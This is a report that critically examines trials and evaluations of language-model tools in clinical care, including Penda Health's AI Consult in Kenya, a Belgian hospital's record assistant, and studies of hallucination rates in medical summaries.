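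A different chatbot, PreA, has already reached a randomised comparative trial. It collects patients' histories before they see a specialist. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes the trial, which randomised 2,138 people at two centres in China and analysed 2,069. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not. Patients and their companions rated ease of communication with the doctor 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without it. Specialists rated PreA's reports as more helpful than the control reports, but this was an easy test because the latter gave only age and sex.

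The Chinese trial had a comparison group, so it could measure a saving of about 1.3 minutes per consultation, whereas the Boston study had only clinicians' impressions. A trial of AMIE would also have to count the supervisor's time. If a doctor still had to watch every chat, the supervision would almost certainly take longer than any time saved in the appointment.

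## A language model assistant in Kenyan primary care, from record review to randomised trial

The Chinese trial of PreA measured consultation times and people's ratings, but not whether patients got better. A trial in Kenya measured this for AI Consult, a language-model assistant at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. AI Consult comments on what these officers type into the patient's record, and patients never see the comments.

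Penda has used two versions. From February 2024, clinicians could press a button to ask for advice. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks visits automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The studies came out in a different order from the care they describe:

| Study | Period of care | Version | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records and interviews | February to October 2024 | 1 | February 2026 |
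| Review of 1,469 records | July to September 2024 | 1 | March 2026 |
| Comparison of almost 40,000 visits | January to April 2025 | 2 | July 2025 |
| Randomised trial | April to July 2025 | 2 | June 2026 |

### Advice at the press of a button

Penda had earlier used fixed rules to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The rules worked well but covered too few of patients' problems, whereas a language model can comment on almost any of them. When a clinician pressed a button, the software sent the details of the visit, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinician could ask for a long consultation, a short summary or a treatment plan.

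Early on, Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases. It gave 85 responses a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, rated 14 as neutral, and found none unsafe. The remaining case had too few notes to assess.

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, combined usage records with the views of 42 staff. Clinicians used the button in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. Some pressed it only when a case seemed complex, which is a serious weakness in a safety tool because a clinician who has mistaken a dangerous illness for a cold will not think the case is complex. Staff also complained about slow internet connections and advice to use medicines unavailable in Kenya. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but the record review suggests that they often did not act on advice even when it was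 useful.

For the record review in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors compared the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

| Finding | Records out of 1,469 |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| Hallucination in the advice | 50 (3.4%) |
| Potentially harmful advice | 115 (7.8%) |
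| Notes unchanged by the advice | 917 (62%) |

Some hallucinations came from abbreviations. For example, the model interpreted "FGC", which clinicians used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The doctors considered 99% of responses to be at least mostly in line with local guidelines, so these must have included at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses.

Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Helpful advice reduced a risk in 118 cases, about 22% of those whose first notes contained a risk. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. A later check of the cases rated most serious found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, but has to change something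 to adopt helpful advice, which may explain part of the difference. Such endorsements are still failures, because the tool was meant to catch these mistakes.

The review is hard to reconcile with Penda's own audit. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none among 99 would be about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. The doctors in the larger review also assessed only the long form of advice, which made up 15% of uses over the eight months. Follow-up records showed no patient harmed by the advice, but without a comparison group the review could not show whether the tool left patients better or worse off.

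Penda advertised for the reviewers on 30 January 2025, the day it began rolling out version 2, so the larger review could not inform the choice to release it. Penda relied on its audit of 100 cases and on clinicians still making every decision.

### Making the alerts work

Version 2 checks the record whenever a clinician moves on from one of five fields, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing but can still overrule it.

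Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also loosened the threshold for red alerts about incomplete histories because clinicians were getting too many. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited to see whether a warning was coming.

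Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently, so the team could see which alerts they would have received. The main measure of use was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first weeks, this was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference.

The team watched clinicians at work and found that responses arrived too slowly, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to help others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the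 rest. Early live evaluation is meant to find problems like these, although Penda found them during a rollout far larger than most such studies.

To measure errors, Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Errors were less common among clinicians with the tool, and the table shows the size of the difference.

| Type of error | First month | Main period, with coaching |
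|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The differences in diagnosis and treatment errors were not statistically significant in the first month, but the reductions in the main period were. Errors remained common. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

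These results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of the software. Only clinicians with the tool received the coaching and rankings, so the study measured the combined effect of all three. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and the doctors who rated visits from those notes may have mistaken better record-keeping for better care. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

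Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without it. In full clinics, three extra minutes per patient could mean longer waits or fewer patients seen, and error rates don't measure this indirect harm.

The abstract gives the number of visits as 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and the calls reached fewer than 40% of patients.

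Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain. The silent model had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The model recommended oxygen, but at the time red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the advice. They found no case in which the advice caused harm, but safety reporting relied on staff and probably missed some problems.

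### How the randomised trial worked

Four days after that comparison ended, a team that included some of the same researchers began a trial designed to measure patients' health. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Two of the investigators held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool.

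The team randomised the 103 clinical officers, giving 52 of them the tool, and counted each patient in the group of the officer who treated them. If it had randomised patients instead, officers would have applied what they learned from alerts to patients in the comparison group.

Randomising clinicians reduced this problem but did not remove it. Version 1 had been available throughout the network for more than a year, and about half the clinicians had just used version 2 for 11 weeks. In the earlier comparison, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. Clinicians who then joined the comparison group would have kept that knowledge, making the tool look less useful than it was.

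The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them on days 3 and 14 knew which officers had the tool.

Six experienced Kenyan family doctors then decided whether each reported event was a failure of treatment or something else, such as a new illness. In this process, called adjudication, two of them assessed each event separately, without seeing the clinician's group or the model's advice, and a third decided if they could not agree. The blinding mattered because the officers knew whether they had the tool, and a doctor on the panel who expected it to work might have excused treatment failures among patients whose officer had it. The panel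 could judge only reported events, so it usually would not see a case where an officer missed high blood pressure but the patient felt well two weeks later.

Investigators had to report each serious adverse event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent data and safety monitoring board within 48 hours of learning about it, with details to follow within a week. The board also reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. These safeguards were stronger than those in the Boston study, where hospital staff on the study team carried out the planned safety review.

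An early review of that size can detect only frequent or obvious harms. The whole trial had 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), or about three per 1,000 patients. An increase from three events to five could be due to chance. The 48-hour rule helps more with single cases, because the board can ask at once whether the officer followed dangerous advice.

### How 2.2% against 2.0% became a 23% reduction

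Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The unadjusted odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, is 1.08. But the main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool.

The reversal is possible because the officers in each group did not see similar numbers of patients at each clinic. At Zimmerman, one of the clinics, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. If one clinic has sicker patients and officers with the tool treat most of them, the tool looks worse in the totals. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

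| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall. A fair analysis compares patients within the same clinic, and here it would show that failures were 20–25% less common with the tool. The trial's statistical model made a similar comparison for 16 clinics. It also accounted for differences between officers, so that one officer with many failures would not dominate the result.

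Adjustment was therefore the right choice, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each, so the data contain little information about how the officers differed. The team also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. These 90 patients were only about 1% of the total, but their number is large relative to the 196 failures.

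The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model that produced these estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, which is sensible when a clinic has few failures, so the 14 estimates are not independent pieces of evidence.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and said this was not statistically significant because failures were rare. It also said that the trial had found no evidence of better outcomes. A reader would still assume that fewer patients in the tool group had treatment failures, when slightly more did. The 23% is a statistical model's estimate of the decrease if the groups had been comparable. The article's explanation for the lack of significance also implies that the reduction was real, which nobody knows.

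The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw percentages, which could leave the opposite impression. Readers need both sets of figures and the confidence interval.

### Why the trial was too small

The team planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

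n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

This assumes that every patient provides independent information. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, because a careful officer is careful with all of them. The correction is called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. The team expected about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only 0.006. Even this slight similarity raises the number of patients needed by half. Allowing for 10% of patients to drop out brings the total for both groups to about 7,700, but the team aimed for 9,000.

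The same calculation shows what smaller effects would require:

| Difference to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.8% | 240,000 |
| Hospital admission or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 180,000 |

The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. After the safety board's first meeting, PATH asked two outside academics how large the trial would have to be to study serious adverse events. Using simulations, they estimated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000.

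Agweyu and colleagues planned for a 2% failure rate in the comparison group and found that rate, although they say failures were less common than they had expected. The more serious problem was their assumption that the tool would halve failures. In the earlier comparison, the tool and coaching together reduced treatment errors by 13%, and many patients recover despite an error or stay ill without one. The team did not have that result when it planned the trial, but halving failures was an ambitious target for a tool whose advice clinicians could ignore.

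At the trial's pace, enrolling 180,000 patients would take more than four years, and the model would be long out of date by then. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so a simpler trial using routine records could enrol them much faster. It would need a better way to find out what happened to patients than the routine calls, which reached fewer than 40% of them.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

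The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had triggered red alerts in the trial. It considered 918 (92%) definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (4%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (72%).

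Officers ignored the model's advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses must have come from officers who followed some of it. An officer might have corrected a dose but not ordered the test that the model also recommended. This is a different design problem from officers dismissing every pop-up. Designers might try putting the most important step first, or checking whether the clinic can provide everything on the list.

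The panel may also have been too strict. It worked from written records, which may not mention that a patient could not afford a test or had already left. Because the panel had to read the model's advice to judge the response, it may have started treating that advice as the standard. A fairer test would ask some experts what they would do before showing them the advice.

The trial's safety review did not cover green signals, which can do harm if they reassure a clinician who has made a mistake. Doctors in the simulation studies sometimes accepted bad advice in much the same way. In the earlier comparison, raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. The colours are clearly informative, but a green tick is wrong too often to justify less checking.

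### Better notes and unchanged outcomes

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These are process measures, which describe what clinicians do. Treatment failure is mainly an outcome measure, which describes what happens to patients, although its definition includes some clinical errors. Process measures usually change sooner and in more patients, so smaller studies can detect the change. They are useful to the extent that the process they measure affects health.

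There is some reason to doubt that care in this trial improved as much as the notes did. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, and a copied treatment plan improves the notes whether or not the patient receives the treatment. The team found little change in the specific actions it could count. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed real improvements, but they do not show that care improved as much as the notes.

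Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the language model cost four cents. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and the four-cent figure excludes software development, training and support. The saving may be real, but it does not yet show that the tool pays for itself.

Another explanation is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may therefore produce only small changes in outcomes. The benefits may also come too late or be too rare for a 14-day study to detect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The alert may have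 changed the boy's life, but even without it he might have seemed fine two weeks later. One such case among 4,693 patients would also hardly affect the failure rate.

The outcome measure can count good care as a failure. In the earlier comparison, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients apparently judge a visit by whether they leave with medicine. If an officer follows the tool's advice not to prescribe a useless antibiotic, the patient may come back sooner with the same cough, and the trial would record a treatment failure.

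A larger trial could use outcomes closer to what the tool is supposed to change, such as whether patients with high blood pressure have it under control after six months. Hospital admissions and deaths would still be worth counting. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports that five language models outscored Kenyan doctors on most measures in written cases. Given this trial's results, such scores are weak evidence that patients will do better.

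### Whether the tool is safe

Agweyu and colleagues state in the trial's abstract that assistance from the language model "was safe". Later in the paper, they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that similar results in the two groups are not evidence of equal safety. The warning is right, and the abstract should have reflected it.

In an unplanned exploratory comparison, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94. The tool could therefore have prevented two or three of these events per 1,000 patients or caused about three. As in the Boston study, where no supervisor had to stop a chat, the numbers are too small to rule out a harm that would matter a great deal in routine use.

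The independent reviewers found that the tool had caused none of the serious adverse events. Such reviews are better at spotting patients who became ill after an officer followed bad advice than cases where a green tick led an officer to look less carefully. Only a comparison of rates between the groups can reveal the second kind of harm, because the record does not show what the officer would have done without the tick.

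To show that the tool was safe in this sense, the team would have had to decide in advance how much extra harm the trial should rule out. Ruling out one additional admission or death per 1,000 patients would take about 180,000 patients, calculated as before. Kenya's medical device regulator did not require the team to set such a limit, because it had decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

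## A language model in a Belgian hospital's records, from pilot to general use

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, gave its staff a language model mainly for finding and summarising what is already in a patient's record, whereas Penda's assistant in Kenya comments on decisions that clinicians have already typed in. Doctors at Saint-Luc had asked for this in workshops. Emergency physicians there need an average of 20 minutes per patient to go through the available documents before a consultation.

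*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the hospital built the assistant into its Epic record system, tested it with 28 doctors for a month, and then opened it to physicians, nurses and students across the hospital. The study examined whether staff would use the assistant, and many did. It provides much less evidence about whether the assistant's answers were right.

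### How the assistant finds its answers

A language model has no knowledge of a particular patient unless someone supplies it. Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. At Saint-Luc, it works roughly as follows:

1. A doctor opens the assistant from a patient's record and types a question. Epic limits the assistant to data that the doctor is already allowed to see.
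2. The software adds the date, the doctor's role and basic facts about the patient, such as age, allergies, chronic conditions and medicines.
3. It adds up to 20 documents from the hospital's files, such as clinical notes and radiology reports, until it reaches 50,000 characters.
4. It can also add up to ten recent letters and reports from the Brussels health network, and search the hospital's procedures and a selection of medical papers. Doctors choose which sources to include.
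5. The model, Qwen3-235B, writes an answer, and the screen lists the documents it received, with links for checking them.

The model runs on the hospital's own server, which cost $400,000, so patient data stay inside the hospital's network.

Retrieval makes answers easier to check, but the model cannot use a document it never received. The limit of 50,000 characters, about 8,000 words, may exclude much of the record of someone who has been ill for years. During the pilot, one doctor complained that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but not pathology reports. The team traced one omission to incorrectly indexed pathology results, which a better model would not have fixed. The model can also misinterpret what it receives. When doctors used it to calculate a bleeding-risk score, it found the right data but did not take into account that one component refers only to active bleeding.

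### What the pilot measured and what decided the roll-out

The pilot doctors were senior volunteers from nine specialties, and they held 482 conversations in a month. In just over five months of general use, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations. Qwen3 sorted the conversations by purpose, using only the title and first message of each.

| Purpose | Pilot | General use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29% | 37% |
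| Summarising | 29% | 27% |
| Diagnosis or decision support | 25% | 11% |
| Drafting notes | 15% | 21% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |

Griot and colleagues report that 18 of the 28 pilot doctors used the assistant daily and that five gave up after trying it. "Daily" seems overstated, because active doctors averaged 2.32 conversations a day, and at that rate the pilot's 482 conversations would fill about 208 days of use, or fewer than 12 for each of the 18. In general use, the reported median of one conversation per user per day must count only days when that user used the assistant, because the average user held about 15 conversations in the whole period. The 55% who used it at least weekly are a share of those who tried it, not of all the hospital's clinicians. Still, staff held about 650 conversations a week with an assistant they were free to ignore, which is good evidence that many found it useful.

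In their summary for general readers, Griot and colleagues write that the hospital opened the assistant to all staff "after positive feedback". The recorded ratings were 25 positive and 22 negative, although doctors may have given more favourable feedback in person. The hospital's medical management authorised the system, its data protection officer reviewed it, and doctors from several specialties tried to find its limitations in a one-hour demonstration. The paper names no error rate or other result that the pilot had to achieve. For most of the month-long pilot, the doctors had access only to the hospital's own documents. The team switched on the complete system only in the last week.

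The team did not measure time saved or effects on patients' health, because that would have required a controlled study, which they considered inappropriate for a first deployment. That is a fair reason for leaving out health outcomes, but counting errors doesn't require a control group. Two doctors could have compared 200 randomly chosen answers with the patients' records. The team avoided reading the answers when it classified conversations, to protect patients' privacy. The study therefore doesn't show how often the assistant was wrong, how often doctors copied its mistakes into their notes, or whether those mistakes affected any patient's care. The summary nevertheless concludes that hospitals can integrate language models "safely", although the evidence shows only that a hospital can integrate one and that staff will use it.

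### Why ratings fell as use grew

Users could rate any answer, choose a reason such as hallucination or omission, and add a comment. Few did so in the pilot, and even fewer did afterwards.

| | Pilot | General use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 815 | About 20,000 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Positive and negative ratings | 25 and 22 | 90 and 100 |

Ratings fell from 47 a month to about 36, while the number of answers per month rose almost fivefold. Griot and colleagues suggest that doctors seldom rated answers because wards are busy, rating was optional, and an answer that was merely good enough gave them little reason to click. They attribute the later decline to the fact that the pilot doctors were volunteers who knew they were being studied. Staff may also stop reporting a familiar fault once they learn to work around it.

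This makes the number of complaints a poor measure of safety. Suppose the assistant gives 4,000 answers a month, 80 of them contain a serious error, and doctors notice 40 of those. If they report one in four of the errors they notice, the hospital receives ten complaints. If they later report only one in 20, it receives two, and might conclude that the assistant had improved although its error rate had not changed. Neither count would include the 40 errors that doctors missed, which are the ones most likely to affect care.

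The ratings were also unreliable. One doctor rated an answer positively while commenting that it described an eye operation incorrectly. The only rating labelled as a hallucination was for a statement that the patient's doctors were considering palliative care. The notes did not mention this, but the doctor confirmed that it was true. Nobody gave feedback on the 73 pilot conversations about drafting notes, even though an error in a note can stay in the record for years.

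A hospital can compare a sepsis alert with patients' later diagnoses, but a summary has no single outcome to check it against, so someone has to read a sample. Griot and colleagues recommend checking conversations systematically or having a second model look for unsafe answers. Hospitals can also require feedback. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the vendor required doctors to rate an AI tool's summaries. The doctors rated 75 of 208 (36%) negatively and commented on 147. Requiring a rating for every answer would soon irritate staff, and some would click anything to continue. Having a reviewer check a random one in 50 answers would be easier to sustain, and at Saint-Luc it would mean about 18 a week.

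### Counting errors in text

Reviewers need to define an error before they can count errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, offer a method for checking notes that a model writes from the transcript of a consultation. Two doctors read each note sentence by sentence and label any sentence that the transcript does not support as a hallucination. They also label any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that is missing from the note as an omission. An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settles disagreements. The team then grades the harm that major errors could cause, on a scale from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients, and combines this grade with how likely the error is.

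The team applied the method to 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote, mostly from mock primary care consultations. It ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the way the software used the model.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

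These percentages make the errors seem rarer than a clinician would find them. Notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were about two hallucinations for every five notes. The omission rate is low partly because its denominator includes every sentence in the conversation, even ones no doctor would write down.

Changing the model's instructions had a large effect on its errors. One revision told the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to write "unknown" when the transcript did not give the status of a problem. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. When another revision had the model first extract a list of facts and then write the note from it, major hallucinations rose from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. In a series of experiments with a more structured format, the team reduced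 major omissions from 61 to none. Because even a sensible-looking change can add errors, a hospital that edits its instructions should repeat the checks.

The best results are probably too optimistic, because the team kept revising the instructions and testing them on the same transcripts. A fair test would use new consultations, preferably real ones. Asgari and colleagues also say they reduced major errors below the rates reported for human notes, but the human figures they cite include errors of any severity. In their own comparison, doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus, which sells a tool for writing clinical notes and promotes the framework on its website (TORTUS's *CREOLA*). The method may still be sound, and the team published its instructions, but a buyer should want someone outside the company to count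 the errors.

Error rates from different studies are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because researchers count different things. Tortus counted sentences, for example, while the 3.4% from Kenya is a share of whole responses. The checklist also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

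### From an error rate to errors per week

A hospital can turn an error rate into something easier to act on:

Major errors left in notes each week = notes per week × major errors per note × share that clinicians fail to correct

Saint-Luc's staff started 3,086 conversations about drafting notes in just under 23 weeks, or about 136 a week. The table below is based on three assumptions: each conversation counts as one note, Tortus's error rates apply, and clinicians fail to correct one major error in five.

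| Instructions | Major hallucinations per note | Major omissions per note | Major errors in drafts per week | Left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 experiments | 0.19 | 0.64 | 112 | 22 |
| Revised, free text | 0.04 | 0.40 | 60 | 12 |
| Revised, structured format | 0.08 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Saint-Luc used a different model and had it draft from records rather than conversations, so this is not an estimate for the hospital. But it shows why the hospital can't rely on ratings. Users submitted about eight ratings a week for everything the assistant did, fewer than the 11 major errors a week that would remain in the drafts even with the best instructions in the table. The 11 is uncertain because it comes from two errors in 25 notes. If the two were in different notes, the true figure could plausibly be from about one to 35 a week.

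The assumption that clinicians correct four errors in five may also be too optimistic. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a drafting tool at NYU Langone Health in New York. In a pilot covering 100 admissions, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had begun as AI drafts. The light editing seems to have been partly due to poor checking, though hospitals often take it as a sign of a good draft.

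### Newer evidence on record summaries

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York posted a preprint about a summarising tool that Epic sells as part of its record system. They examined 706 summaries from seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers split the summaries into individual factual claims and used an AI system to check each one. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

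The researchers validated the checker on five summaries, where it agreed with doctors on 97% of 295 claims. Even if every disagreement was a false alarm, and the checker raised false alarms at the same rate elsewhere, almost 9% of claims would still be hallucinations. But five summaries are too few to show that it works equally well on the other summaries. Yesil Science also gives no breakdown by severity, so the seven errors might be wrong dates or wrong diagnoses.

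The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Many notes in a hospital record repeat one another, so the percentage alone does not show what was lost, but it is alarming if the unused notes contained something the doctor needed. When users regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the first in only 38% of pairs. Some differences may reflect new notes, but a doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next is correct. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. Yesil Science treats this as a sign of distrust, but the share is too high if the hallucination rate is anywhere near 12%.

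A study at five London hospitals was more favourable. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026) compared 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini with 649 by clinicians. A discharge summary records what happened in hospital and what the patient's next doctor needs to do. Reviewers checked both kinds against the full record. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that they were 22.2 percentage points more likely to approve an AI summary with few or no edits than a clinician's. They gave 26.2% of the AI's clinical summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'.

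This was an in silico evaluation, despite the word "trial" in Yesil's headline. The patients had been admitted in 2022 and 2023, and the AI summaries played no part in their care. The test may also have favoured the model. A clinician may correctly write something that never reached the record, as in the Belgian case of palliative care, and a reviewer checking the summary against the record could call it unsupported. But the team had made good progress since its earlier development study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, which set aside only nine hospital stays for testing.

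The London result may not apply to other hospitals, because the comparison depends on how well each hospital's doctors write. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. They found the AI summaries more concise, less complete and about as correct as the doctors' summaries. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

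A Stanford study comes closest to an early live evaluation. From August 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received AI drafts of their patients' discharge summaries by secure email every morning for ten weeks, according to Stanford University (2026). They used text from the drafts in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates. They also gave detailed safety feedback on 100 drafts, about a quarter of the number of discharges, whereas the Belgian doctors rated 6% of answers. The Stanford doctors found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88% of the unedited drafts could not cause harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Two independent investigators reviewed that draft immediately and decided that it posed no risk, according to TechTarget.

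The study included only 11 doctors, and they were judging drafts meant to save them work. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, but with so few doctors and no comparison group, the cause could have been a quieter season. Still, the hospital learned what kinds of errors the drafts contained before deciding on wider use.

A larger test before general use is also feasible. According to a trial registration copied by Syfrah, an American health system randomly assigned 284 outpatient doctors to work with or without a summarising tool for 90 days before introducing it everywhere.

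### Whether a summary is decision support

Decision support includes information about a particular patient as well as advice, so a tool that only summarises records can count as decision support. Its developers could argue that DECIDE-AI doesn't apply because the tool doesn't explicitly detect, diagnose, predict or recommend anything, but a doctor who reads a summary instead of the record depends on what the software includes. If the summary leaves out an allergy to penicillin, the doctor may prescribe penicillin.

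Tortus's definition of a major error can help decide which tools the guideline should cover. If a wrong or missing sentence could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, the text is informing a decision and the guideline should apply. That includes discharge summaries, because a family doctor will act on them even if the hospital doctors have finished making their own decisions. It probably excludes a tool that turns a finished note into billing codes.

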